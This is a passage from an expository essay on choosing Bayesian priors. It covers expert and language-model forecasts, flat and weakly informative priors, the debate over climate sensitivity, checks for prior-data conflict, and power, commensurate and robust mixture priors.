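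### Experts who beat a coin toss

One group of experts did forecast trials with some success. Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, collected 1,217 forecasts from 148 cancer specialists about 25 randomised trials. Half of the specialists first practised on five finished trials and learned how accurate they had been. The Brier scores were 0.21 with this training and 0.22 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both were significantly better than 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50%. The areas under the curve were 0.73 with training and 0.70 without it.

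This contradicts the survey of investigators less than it might seem to. The investigators' score for the primary outcome has a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.30, which includes 0.22, and both groups were about equally good at telling the trials apart. The main difference is that the investigators were more optimistic. Someone who chose to spend years leading a trial presumably had high hopes for it, while a specialist judging a set of trials in the field has less reason to favour any one of them. The studies also asked about different things. The investigators' worst forecasts were about recruitment and deadlines, where they were predicting their own performance, while Doussau and colleagues asked only about results.

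Having many forecasters per trial also helps if someone averages their forecasts. If one expert says 20%, another says 80%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.04, an average of 0.34, but their pooled forecast of 50% scores 0.25. A forecast pooled this way never scores worse than the average of its members' scores. Doussau and colleagues collected roughly 49 forecasts per trial, which could be pooled, whereas the survey had no other forecasts to pool with each investigator's. Pooling averages out the errors that differ between experts but leaves the ones they share, as in the TOXO trial.

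### Do test questions pick out the better experts?

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) is the largest record of how Cooke's method performs. It covers 49 panels with 530 experts and 580 test questions, such as how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The experts gave a median and a 90% interval for each question. About three-quarters of them failed a test of whether the true answers fell inside their intervals as often as they should. This is a poor result, because with around 12 questions per panel the test can only catch fairly large errors.

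The experts differed in ability. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times to see how much the experts would differ by luck alone. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels, compared with the two or three panels expected by luck.

To test performance weighting, Cooke and colleagues set the weights on 80% of the questions and scored the combined distributions on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 panels on a score that multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness, which is higher for narrower distributions. The gain came from narrower distributions, because on accuracy alone equal weights averaged 0.54 and performance weights 0.43, where a perfect assessor would average 0.50. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same panels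 in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, and four of their five measures of accuracy favoured performance weights. Cooke, who invented the method, worked on both studies. The test on held-out questions is the more demanding of the two, so an analyst who worries more about overconfidence than vagueness could reasonably prefer equal weights.

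The weights can also be unstable. A panel of 20 ice-sheet experts answered 16 test questions, and analysts calculated the weights from different subsets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight with at least one subset, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the subset.

Averaging experts' probability distributions is clearly better than averaging the endpoints of their intervals. If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either interval and overlaps neither. Averaging the distributions spreads the result between 0 and 11. In the Salmonella question, the true answer was 200. The average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200.

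### Priors from language models

Large language models answer in seconds, so researchers have started to elicit priors from them. How well these priors perform depends on what they are compared with. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, found that models with these priors needed fewer data points to reach a given accuracy than models with an uninformative prior. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, asked six language models to estimate 178 statistics that are unlikely to have appeared in print, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The priors were about as accurate as an estimate from five real observations. When combined with five observations, a prior from OpenAI's o4-mini gave a better estimate than a flat prior about 70% of the time. With 30 observations, it did so 50% of the time for health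 statistics, which is no advantage, and 82% of the time for company finances.

In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) compared language-model priors for regression coefficients with a stronger baseline than a flat prior, the best of several standard priors centred on zero. Some of these standard priors use the data to decide how strongly to pull estimates towards zero. The comparison covered 18 public datasets, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, with 20 observations from each. The language model's priors reduced prediction error on six datasets, by 1.7% to 7.4%. On eight the difference was small, and on four the error rose by 8.8% to 57%. In a separate test on New York house sales from May and June 2026, too recent for the model to have memorised, the priors cut the error by 5.8% with 20 sales but gave no advantage with 100. Both tests used a small, cheap model, Google's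 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a stronger model might do better.

A regression coefficient measures the effect of one feature with the others held fixed. Much of the error arose because the language models tended to give the effect of each feature without adjusting for the others. Large houses have more bathrooms, for instance, so most of the price difference associated with an extra bathroom is due to size. A human expert could easily make the same mistake.

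Zou and Liu found that language models' errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased questions and models from different companies, and that the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (Evans, Felland and colleagues, 2025) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave nearly equivalent priors for a study of glioblastoma, a brain cancer, and that a radiation oncologist judged the priors sensible. The oncologist's opinion is some evidence that the priors are accurate, but the agreement between the models adds very little because their errors are likely to be correlated.

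Language models also give intervals that are far too narrow. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, and their 95% intervals contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models were more accurate, but settings that made a model reason for longer brought no consistent improvement. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, 44% coverage means that the standard deviation should be about 3.4 times as large, so the prior should count as about an eleventh as many observations as its stated width implies. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler, Hellton and colleagues, 2025) had three models propose priors for heart disease and for the strength of concrete. The models got the direction of every effect right, but many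 of their more confident priors were too narrow to fit the data.

A panel of simulated experts has the same problem. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave language models five expert personas and asked them to predict how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. The predictions correlated strongly with the real success rates (0.91 to 0.98 for the two leading models), but the panel could see the other agents' results, which makes this easier than stating a prior from scratch. The panellists' plausible ranges still contained the truth in only 39% to 80% of cases.

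The most direct test in medicine gave less encouraging results than its summary suggests. Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025), in *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, used language-model priors to predict side effects among 468 prostate-cancer patients at 125 sites. In their table, 5 of the 12 versions did better than an established prior from earlier research, 6 did worse and 1 tied, although they report that all 12 did better. The differences are small compared with the variation between test runs. They also report that the best version matched the established prior with 20% less data, but they chose that version after seeing how all 12 performed.

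### Allowing for the errors that recur

The evidence suggests that experts supply more accurate priors when they have no stake in the result, when the questions concern things they have seen happen, and when test questions are used to identify who is reliable. In Cooke's panels, the quality of the best expert mattered more than the number of experts or whether they met as a group. Brief training did not make the cancer specialists more accurate, though it may still stop people from misreading the questions.

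Experts are so often optimistic, and their intervals so often too narrow, that an analyst could adjust for both in advance. For example, the oncologist who expected a hazard ratio of 0.80 had an opinion that carried as much information as 185 deaths. If the analyst halves the expected benefit on the log scale, which moves the centre to 0.89, and doubles the standard deviation, the prior carries only as much information as about 46 deaths. In the trial with 100 deaths and an estimated hazard ratio of 0.70, the posterior estimate stays at 0.76, but the 95% credible interval widens from 0.61–0.96 to 0.55–1.05, and the probability that the drug lowers the risk falls from 99% to 95%. These adjustments are only illustrative. The cancer trials suggest that the effects planners expect need shrinking, but they don't show how much to shrink the opinion of an oncologist who has no part in the trial.

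## Is a flat prior the safe choice when little is known?

A flat prior gives equal weight to all values on some chosen scale. When there is little data, the choice of scale, and of where it ends, can change the answer as much as an expert's opinion would. An analyst might still prefer a flat prior because experts are so often optimistic and overconfident. Statisticians often call such a prior noninformative, which is a fair name when there is plenty of data.

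### Flat on which scale?

A prior that is flat for a rate is not flat for the logarithm of that rate. If θ has density p(θ), and φ is the same quantity on another scale, then

$$p(\varphi) = p(\theta)\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\varphi}\right|$$

The last factor is constant only if the conversion is a straight line, as it is from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Models for yes-or-no outcomes usually work with log-odds. On that scale, a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 looks vague, but it puts about 65% of its probability on rates below 1% or above 99%, compared with 2% for a prior that is flat on the rate itself. Rates of 1% and 99% have log-odds of −4.6 and 4.6, both within half a standard deviation of the mean. A prior predictive check would quickly show the problem, because almost everyone or almost no one would respond in most simulated trials.

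Whether the scale of a flat prior matters depends on the data. When 12 of 20 patients respond, the posterior mean is 59% with a flat prior on the rate and 60% with a flat prior on the log-odds. In the secukinumab trial, 1 of 6 placebo patients responded, and from those six patients alone the two priors give posterior means of 25% and 17%, although neither prior contains outside knowledge. The FDA says that no single way of expressing a lack of information is universally preferred, and it advises companies to work out at the design stage what a prior on one scale implies on another.

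### How much groups differ

Models that borrow information between trials or regions need a prior for the between-group standard deviation τ. A flat prior is riskier here because the information about τ depends mainly on the number of groups, not on how many people each one contains. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, uses eight experiments on coaching for the SAT, a US college admission test scored from 200 to 800. As in the liraglutide example, a school's own result gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + s²), where s is its standard error. If s is 15 points, the weight is 4% when τ is 3 points, 64% when τ is 20, and 98% when τ is 100.

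With all eight schools, a flat prior on τ worked well, and most of the posterior lay below 20 points. With only three of the schools, the posterior had a long tail of unreasonably high values, so the model would have pooled the schools' estimates too little. With one or two groups, a flat prior does not give a valid posterior, because the total probability would be infinite.

A flat prior on the logarithm of τ never gives a valid posterior in this model, because the data cannot rule out a τ of zero, which is infinitely far away on the log scale. Many analysts have instead used an inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior on τ², which is proper but has a sharp peak near zero. In the eight-school example, this prior pulled τ towards zero, and an inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior gave a different answer again. In a trial that borrows data from old placebo groups, such a peak would give the old patients too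 much weight.

For fewer than about five groups, Gelman recommended a half-Cauchy prior, a heavy-tailed curve that here had half its probability below 25 points. In a later blog post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, Gelman (2018) reported that he had moved away from uniform priors for τ and now favoured a half-normal with a standard deviation of 1. In the simulations of *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors, the family that includes the half-Cauchy, usually gave less biased estimates of τ than inverse-gamma priors, but the inverse-gamma priors had similar coverage with shorter intervals.

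### Climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have argued for about two decades over using flat priors to estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Many of their analyses used a uniform prior from 0 to 10 °C. Before any data are considered, this prior puts 70% of the probability above 3 °C and 40% above 6 °C.

An equally natural scale is the feedback λ, the extra heat the planet sheds to space per degree of warming. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the sensitivity is S = 3.7/λ. Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, combined three priors with the same evidence. The two uniform priors cover the same sensitivities, from 0.37 to 10 °C. The half-Cauchy prior has half its probability above 5 °C. The last three columns give the 5–95% range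 of the posterior, in °C.

| Prior | Prior probability that S exceeds 3 °C | Last ice age | Warming since the 19th century | Year-to-year variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in S | 73% | 1.0–4.2 | 1.2–6.3 | 1.2–6.9 |
| Uniform in λ | 9% | 0.5–3.0 | 1.0–3.1 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Half-Cauchy in S | 66% | 1.0–3.8 | 1.1–5.0 | 1.2–5.2 |

The lower ends are fairly close, but the upper ends, which matter most for planning against severe warming, can differ by a factor of two.

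Another problem with the uniform prior in S is that the upper limit of the posterior depends on where the analyst cuts off the prior. The year-to-year data give λ = 2.3 with a standard error of 0.7, so a λ of zero, which means infinite sensitivity, is 3.3 standard errors away. As S increases, the likelihood therefore levels off at about 0.5% of its maximum instead of falling to zero. With a cut-off at 10 °C, the 95th percentile is 6.9 °C. Repeating the calculation with a cut-off at 20 °C gives about 12 °C, and at 100 °C it gives about 77 °C.

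Annan and Hargreaves had already criticized the uniform prior in a 2011 paper, arguing that it has "unacceptable properties" (quoted in Curry, 2011, *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*). Many published estimates gave climate sensitivities above 6 °C a probability of more than 5%. With priors that Annan and Hargreaves considered reasonable, the 95% upper limit was close to 4 °C.

Before the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), Frame, Allen and colleagues defended the uniform prior in a 2005 paper, arguing that the prior should be flat in whatever quantity the analyst wants to forecast. Climate Audit's *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (2014) rebuts that defence. The 2005 paper's rule settles the choice of scale, but the evidence then implies different things about the planet depending on which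 quantity the analyst wants to forecast. The rule also doesn't specify where to cut off the prior.

Curry objected to the alternative too, arguing that scientists know too little about the climate to justify any single probability distribution. Curry preferred methods that give lower and upper bounds on each probability. Annan and Hargreaves agree that no prior can represent complete ignorance, but conclude that researchers should state their priors openly and test several.

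A calculation that doesn't state a prior can still imply one. For their own 2006 estimate of climate sensitivity, Annan and Hargreaves drew random values of past temperature and heating and divided the temperature by the heating. *Comment on "Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity"* (Henriksson, Arjas and colleagues, 2010) criticised the estimate for using probability densities and likelihoods interchangeably. Annan and Hargreaves later found that this kind of calculation implies a prior in which high sensitivity goes with weak heating, and they confirm that they had not chosen that prior deliberately.

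The most thorough assessment, *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020), used a uniform prior in λ as its baseline. It combined evidence from physical processes, the historical record and past climates, and arrived at a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C. Under other plausible assumptions the range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C. For its 2021 report, the IPCC judged how well each line of evidence supported the range, rather than combining the evidence through a formal prior, and settled on a likely range of 2.5 to 4.0 °C. The IPCC had only medium confidence in the upper bound, as Marvel and Webb (2025) note in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth’s climate sensitivity*.

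Marvel and Webb, who both worked on the 2020 assessment, show that the choice of evidence can matter as much as the prior. With a uniform prior in λ, the 5–95% range for sensitivity is 1.2 to 3.7 °C using the assessment's ice-age data and 2.6 to 4.7 °C using another team's. They also let λ change with the planet's temperature, which adds a second unknown. Flat priors on both unknowns made a negative sensitivity look more likely than most scientists would believe, while a prior for the second unknown based on published studies narrowed the result considerably. For future assessments, they recommend that experts state their priors and that organisers weight the experts equally before the data come in.

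Later estimates of climate sensitivity still disagree, largely over how to interpret evidence from the ice ages. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* reuses the 2020 assessment's method and code but corrects for where on the planet the cooling occurred. The newsletter writer justdean reports in *Climate Sensitivity* that this paper's range is 2.1 to 4.1 °C, compared with 4.8 ± 1.2 °C from Hansen and colleagues (2023), who did not apply that correction.

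### Letting a formula choose the prior

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same answer on every scale. The prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information I(θ), which measures how precisely the data could be expected to pin down θ at each of its possible values:

$$p(\theta) \propto \sqrt{I(\theta)}$$

For a response rate, this gives a Beta(½, ½) prior. With 1 responder among 6 patients, the posterior mean is 21%, between the 25% and 17% that the two flat priors give.

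For the year-to-year climate data, the standard error of λ is 0.7 whatever the true λ, so the Jeffreys prior is flat in λ. The ordinary 90% confidence interval for λ runs from 1.15 to 3.45. Dividing 3.7 by each end gives 1.1 to 3.2 °C, the same range as in the table. The main attraction of such priors is that, with one unknown and a reasonably large sample, their credible intervals have close to the stated coverage.

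José Bernardo's reference prior maximises the information the data are expected to add, in the limit of a very large sample. With one unknown it usually coincides with the Jeffreys prior, but with several unknowns the two can differ. For normally distributed measurements with unknown mean and standard deviation σ, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/σ² and the reference prior to 1/σ. With three measurements, the 95% interval for the mean has 95% coverage under the reference prior but only 88% under the Jeffreys prior. The reference prior can also depend on which quantity the analyst declares to be of main interest, so two analysts with the same model and data can use different reference priors.

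Annan and Hargreaves object that a Jeffreys prior gives little or no probability to values that could not be detected from the data. Even very different high sensitivities produce similar observations, so the prior flat in λ puts less than 3% of its probability above 6 °C. This is a serious fault in safety work, because a danger is not less likely just because it is hard to measure. Gelman and colleagues add that the mathematical justification for these priors assumes a strong signal, which many modern problems lack.

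### The case for weakly informative priors

Gelman defines a weakly informative prior as a proper distribution that deliberately contains less information than the analyst has. In a model on the log-odds scale, for example, an analyst can usually be sure that the effect of a yes-or-no factor is below 10, since an effect that large would multiply the odds by about 22,000. A weakly informative prior needs no panel of experts, and it excludes the absurd values that a flat prior allows. For the three schools, the half-Cauchy prior removed much of the unrealistic tail without distorting the rest of the posterior.

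Critics can reply that analysts choose these priors for convenience. Gelman and colleagues admit that the idea is hazier than its rivals and that they have no good recommendation for how heavy the tails should be. The title of the 2018 post mentions computation, and the recommended default has changed several times. A default also makes hidden assumptions about units. Applied to SAT points, a half-normal with a standard deviation of 1 would put 95% of its probability on a τ below 2 points, and the model would pool the schools almost completely.

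Weakly informative priors can also imply implausible predictions when combined, as in the income model. Suppose a model predicts a disease from 100 unrelated factors, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and every coefficient has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. The 100 contributions add up to log-odds with a standard deviation of about 10, so the priors again imply that most people have a risk below 1% or above 99%.

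These are good reasons to check a weakly informative prior, but not to prefer a flat one, which is at least as convenient and usually harder to defend. Gelman treats weakly informative priors as provisional, so an analyst who gets a senseless posterior goes back and adds the missing knowledge. In a drug trial, the FDA wants the prior fixed beforehand, so the analyst has to check and revise it using simulated data before the trial starts.

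### When a flat prior does no harm

A flat prior is harmless when the data narrow the answer to a range where any reasonable prior would be nearly flat. Annan and Hargreaves give the example of a measurement of 74.6 with a standard error of 0.25. Someone who had expected about 100, give or take 20, ends up with practically the same posterior as someone with a flat prior.

They contrast this with timing a stone dropped from the height of a man's head, using a stopwatch with a standard error of 0.25 seconds. A reading of 0.60 seconds is unremarkable, but combined with a flat prior on the time, it implies a 16% chance that the man is shorter than 60 centimetres and a 16% chance that he is taller than 3.5 metres. A useful test is therefore to compare the standard error with the range of values that were plausible beforehand.

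The scale on which a prior is flat matters little under similar conditions. With 120 responders among 200 patients, flat priors on the rate and on the log-odds give posterior means within about 0.1 percentage points of each other. Gelman and colleagues found that the choice of scale also made essentially no difference in the sex-ratio survey, because the share of girls is far from 0 and 1. A flat prior on another scale would therefore have led to essentially the same misleading result.

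Even with ample data, a flat prior is unsuitable for comparing models by their marginal likelihood p(y), the denominator in Bayes' theorem. Gelman and colleagues show that widening a prior's standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 can leave the posterior practically unchanged while cutting p(y) by a factor of about ten. An analyst could make a model look ten times worse than its rival by widening its prior, with no visible effect on the estimates.

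## How can a wrong prior be detected and its effect limited?

Although the marginal likelihood p(y) is a poor tool for comparing models with vague priors, it can help detect a wrong prior. It is the probability of the data under the prior and the likelihood together, and an analyst can compare it with the probabilities of other possible results. If the observed result is among the least probable, the prior or the likelihood is probably wrong.

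The posterior alone does not reveal a wrong prior. Suppose earlier trials suggest that a treatment improves a score by 0.5 points, and the analyst's prior for the effect is normal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A new trial measures the effect with a standard error of 0.15, so the prior gets 2.25 times as much weight as the trial. If the trial's estimate is zero, the posterior mean is still 0.35, with a 95% credible interval from 0.18 to 0.51. A reader who saw only the posterior would think that the treatment almost certainly works.

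### Checking the data against the prior

Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, proposed a check that works like a p-value. The analyst lists every result that could have occurred and adds up the prior predictive probabilities of those that were no more probable than the actual one:

$$P = \Pr\{\,p(y) \le p(y_{\text{obs}})\,\}$$

*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) gives an example with a Beta(4,16) prior for a success rate, which has a mean of 0.2 and the weight of 20 observations. If 10 new observations include 3 successes, P is 0.42 and there is no reason for concern, but if they include 8, P is 0.0013. Box saw this check as a frequentist step that Bayesian analysis needs, because Bayes' theorem takes the model as given and can't show that it is wrong.

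A small P doesn't show whether the fault lies in the prior or the likelihood. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, separate the two. They define a prior-data conflict as a case where the prior gives little or no probability to the values of the unknown that would explain the data well. The analyst checks the likelihood first, because if no value of the unknown explains the data, it makes no sense to blame the prior. The check on the prior then uses only the part of the data that carries information about the unknown. For a response rate, this is the number of responders. If the first 12 patients respond and the last 8 do not, the order casts doubt on exchangeability, but it doesn't show whether the Beta prior was reasonable.

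For a normal prior with mean θ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and an estimate y with standard error s, the check is an ordinary z-test:

$$z = \frac{|y-\theta_0|}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+s^2}}$$

In the example, an estimate of 0 gives z = 0.5/0.18 = 2.8 and P = 0.006, a clear conflict with the prior. For the Beta(3,7) prior and 12 responders among 20, P is 0.09, so those data are only mildly surprising.

In small trials, a conflict between the prior and the data often goes undetected. If the treatment's true effect is 0.25, half of what the prior suggests, the P value for conflict falls below 0.05 in only about a quarter of trials. In the rest, the analyst sees no warning, although the prior on average pulls the estimate up from 0.25 to 0.42.

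A prior can also pass the check by being vague. With a Beta(1,1) prior, every number of responders is equally probable beforehand, so P is always 1. A diffuse prior can avoid conflict and still bias the analysis (*Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios*, 2014). For continuous data, P also depends on the scale, as flat priors do, so two equivalent summaries of the same data can give different values of P (*Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference*, 2022).

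Evans and Moshonov acknowledge that it is hard to know what to do after finding a conflict. Changing the prior until the conflict disappears has little scientific justification, and someone who sincerely holds the prior belief may decide to keep it. The best remedy is more data. For a response rate, they show that a Beta(a,b) prior can move the most probable value by at most (a + b − 2)/(a + b + n − 2) compared with a flat prior, where n is the number of patients. With a Beta(3,7) prior, the shift can't exceed 5 percentage points once there are 152 patients, however wrong the prior is.

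### Changing the prior to see what happens

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other priors that a reasonable person might have chosen, as the comparison of flat, sceptical and oncologist's priors for the cancer drug did on a small scale. Its value depends on which alternatives are included. Box makes a similar point about comparing whole models. Three candidates might have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, yet a fourth that nobody thought of could be a thousand times more probable than all three together.

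A tipping-point analysis finds the prior that would reverse the decision, so the analyst doesn't have to list alternative priors. Suppose the regulator requires a 95% probability that the cancer drug lowers the risk. With a flat prior the probability is 96%, but a sceptical prior carrying only as much information as 18 deaths would reverse the decision, so the case based on the data alone is fragile. The oncologist's prior carried as much information as 185 deaths and was centred on a hazard ratio of 0.80. With that prior, the drug passes unless the centre moves to about 0.90. Reviewers can then debate whether the oncologist could have overestimated the benefit by a factor of two. Investigators' forecasts for their own trials suggest that this is quite possible.

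For models with many unknowns, checking every prior by hand takes too long. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, automate part of the work in a software package called *priorsense*. The package raises the prior to a power α close to 1, which strengthens the prior if α is above 1 and weakens it if α is below 1. For a normal prior, this divides the standard deviation by √α. The package does the same to the likelihood, which resembles having more or fewer observations. It avoids fitting the model again by giving each random draw from the original posterior a weight of p(θ)^(α−1) for the prior, or p(y|θ)^(α−1) for the likelihood.

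*priorsense* then measures how far the posterior of each unknown moves. Kallioinen and colleagues treat a score of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a bell-shaped posterior, this corresponds roughly to a shift of 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles. They interpret the scores as follows:

| Sensitive to the prior? | Sensitive to the likelihood? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The data dominate, as intended |
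| Yes | Yes | The prior and the data conflict |
| Yes | Hardly | The data say little compared with the prior |

In the treatment example with an estimate of 0, doubling the power of the prior moves the posterior mean from 0.35 to 0.41, while doubling the power of the likelihood moves it to 0.26. Opposite movements like these indicate a conflict between the prior and the data. The last row of the table covers cases such as a side effect thought to affect one person in 1,000 that none of 100 patients has had.

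Kallioinen and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts body fat from 13 simpler measurements. They gave every coefficient a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which looked reasonable in a prior predictive check. The estimates also looked reasonable, but the coefficient for wrist size had scores of 0.12 for the prior and 0.09 for the likelihood. Wrists vary much less than waists (the variances were 0.83 and about 103), so a plausible coefficient for wrists is much larger, and the prior pulled it towards zero. Rescaling the priors to suit each measurement changed the wrist coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86.

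They warn against adjusting priors repeatedly until the warnings stop. The change was reasonable here because nobody had meant the original prior to be informative. If it had come from real knowledge, changing it after seeing the data might not have been appropriate. *priorsense* can't detect harm from a flat prior, because raising a flat prior to a power leaves it flat. Power-scaling also can't directly move a prior's centre. In their simulations, a severe enough conflict between the prior and the data reduced the sensitivity to the likelihood, because the prior had begun to overwhelm the data. An analyst could mistake this for weak data.

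### Simulating trials in which the prior is wrong

All these checks need data, but analysts can also test a prior before a trial starts by simulating many trials in which the true effect disagrees with it and counting the wrong decisions. The FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which the company will use on the real data, from design priors, which generate the true effects in the simulations. It asks for pessimistic design priors as well as optimistic ones.

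For the treatment example, we can calculate how often a useless treatment would pass without simulation. Suppose the company declares success if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5%. With a flat prior, a useless treatment would pass 2.5% of the time. With the informative prior, it would pass more than 99.9% of the time, because the effect observed in the new trial would have to be worse than about −0.6 for the treatment to fail. The FDA describes the same problem in trials on children, where the adult results alone would often meet the success criteria if the company used them as the prior at full strength.

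### Giving old data less weight

The simplest way to limit the damage is to weaken the prior in advance. A power prior raises the likelihood of the external data y₀ to a power a between 0 and 1:

$$p(\theta) \propto p(y_0 \mid \theta)^{a}\; p_0(\theta)$$

Here p₀ is a vague starting prior, and each old patient counts as a fraction a of a new one. For example, setting the power a to 0.084 would make the 513 old placebo patients in the secukinumab case count as 43, the weight the investigators gave them.

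The drawback is that the discount is the same whether or not the old and new data agree. In the treatment example, a power of 0.13 reduces the posterior mean from 0.35 to 0.11 when the new estimate is 0. But if the new estimate is 0.5, as predicted, the same power discards 87% of the useful earlier information.

A commensurate prior lets the discount on the old data depend on how well they agree with the new data. The analyst assumes that the new trial's true effect varies around the old one with a standard deviation δ, and gives δ its own prior. If the new trial's estimate is 0, the posterior mean is 0.35 when δ is 0 and the old data count in full, 0.16 when δ is 0.2, and 0.04 when δ is 0.5. A large gap between the old and new results makes larger values of δ more probable, so the model borrows less. But one old trial and one new trial provide only one difference from which to estimate δ,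 so the answer depends heavily on the prior for δ, as it does on the prior for the between-trial standard deviation in a meta-analysis of very few trials.

### The robust mixture prior

A robust mixture prior combines an informative distribution with a vague one. The weights express how likely the analyst thinks it is that the old data apply to the new trial. Suppose the analyst gives a weight of 0.8 to the informative prior from the example and 0.2 to a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

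$$p(\theta) = 0.8\,\text{Normal}(0.5,\,0.1^2) + 0.2\,\text{Normal}(0,\,1^2)$$

Bayes' theorem updates each part separately, and then updates the weights according to how well each part predicted the estimate. The informative part predicted a normal distribution around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.15²) = 0.18. The vague part predicted one around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.01. If the estimate is 0.5, the heights of these two curves at 0.5 are 2.21 and 0.35, so the informative part's new weight is

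$$\frac{0.8 \times 2.21}{0.8 \times 2.21 + 0.2 \times 0.35} \approx 0.96$$

If the estimate is 0, the heights are 0.047 and 0.395, and the weight on the informative part falls to 0.32. The posterior mean would be 0.35 with the informative part alone and 0 with the vague part alone, so the combined posterior mean is 0.32 × 0.35 ≈ 0.11.

| Estimate in the new trial | Weight of the informative part afterwards | Posterior mean with the mixture | Posterior mean with the informative prior alone |
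|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| −0.25 | 0.004 | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The mixture borrows almost everything from the prior when the data agree with it and almost nothing when they disagree badly, but it works less well when the disagreement is moderate. For example, it pulls an estimate of 0.15 up to 0.34, nearly as far as the informative prior alone would. An error of this size is also the hardest to notice, since the conflict check gives P = 0.052.

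A single posterior mean can also hide the shape of a mixture posterior. After an estimate of 0, the posterior has one peak near 0, for the case where the old trials don't apply, and another near 0.35, for the case where they do. The mean of 0.11 falls between them, so showing the whole curve is better.

When the treatment is useless, the mixture prior leads to far fewer wrong decisions than the informative prior, but still more than a flat prior. Under the same 97.5% rule, a useless treatment passes about 13% of the time with the mixture, but a treatment with a true effect of 0.25 passes 70% of the time, compared with 38% under the flat prior. *Robust Incorporation of Historical Information with Known Type I Error Rate Inflation* (Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider, 2022) notes that where a best possible test exists, borrowing historical information can't raise power without also raising the type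 I error rate.

The starting weight is a judgement that the data cannot settle. If the analyst had chosen 0.5 instead of 0.8, the posterior mean for an estimate of 0 would have been 0.04, and with 0.95 it would have been 0.24. The width of the vague part matters just as much. Raising its standard deviation from 1 to 10 increases the posterior mean to 0.29, even though the wider distribution looks more cautious. A very wide distribution gives little probability to any particular result, including 0, so the informative part keeps a weight of 0.83. The marginal likelihood causes this problem, as it does when an analyst compares models with vague priors.

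Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider object that weights like these have no simple relation to the error rates that regulators care about. For trials that compare a single group with a fixed value, they propose setting the success threshold directly, so that the type I error rate changes linearly from its usual value at a weight of 0 to the rate implied by the informative prior at a weight of 1. If the treatment example were such a trial, a company willing to accept a 10% error rate could use a weight of only about 0.08. The FDA advises against using the type I error rate to measure how much a trial borrows, partly because that rate is calculated assuming no effect, while the prior assumes there is one. Both positions are reasonable, because a company can report the error rate to show what happens if the old evidence is misleading without treating it as a measure of borrowing.

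### When the likelihood is wrong

None of these methods helps if the likelihood is wrong. More data will eventually correct a poor prior that gives some probability to the truth, but with a wrong likelihood, more data usually make the posterior narrower around the wrong answer. The posterior then generally concentrates on the version of the model closest to the truth as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, 2013). That version can be good for some purposes and terrible for others.

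They give the example of a normal model fitted to data that aren't normal. With enough data, the model gets the mean and standard deviation right. But the true probability of a value six or more standard deviations from the mean could be as much as 14 million times what the model implies. They call this comparison "almost perversely extreme", because even a moderate amount of such data would be obviously not normal. A more realistic danger is a distribution that looks normal in the middle but has somewhat fatter tails. It could take a very large sample to notice the difference, and a safety engineer may care only about the tails.

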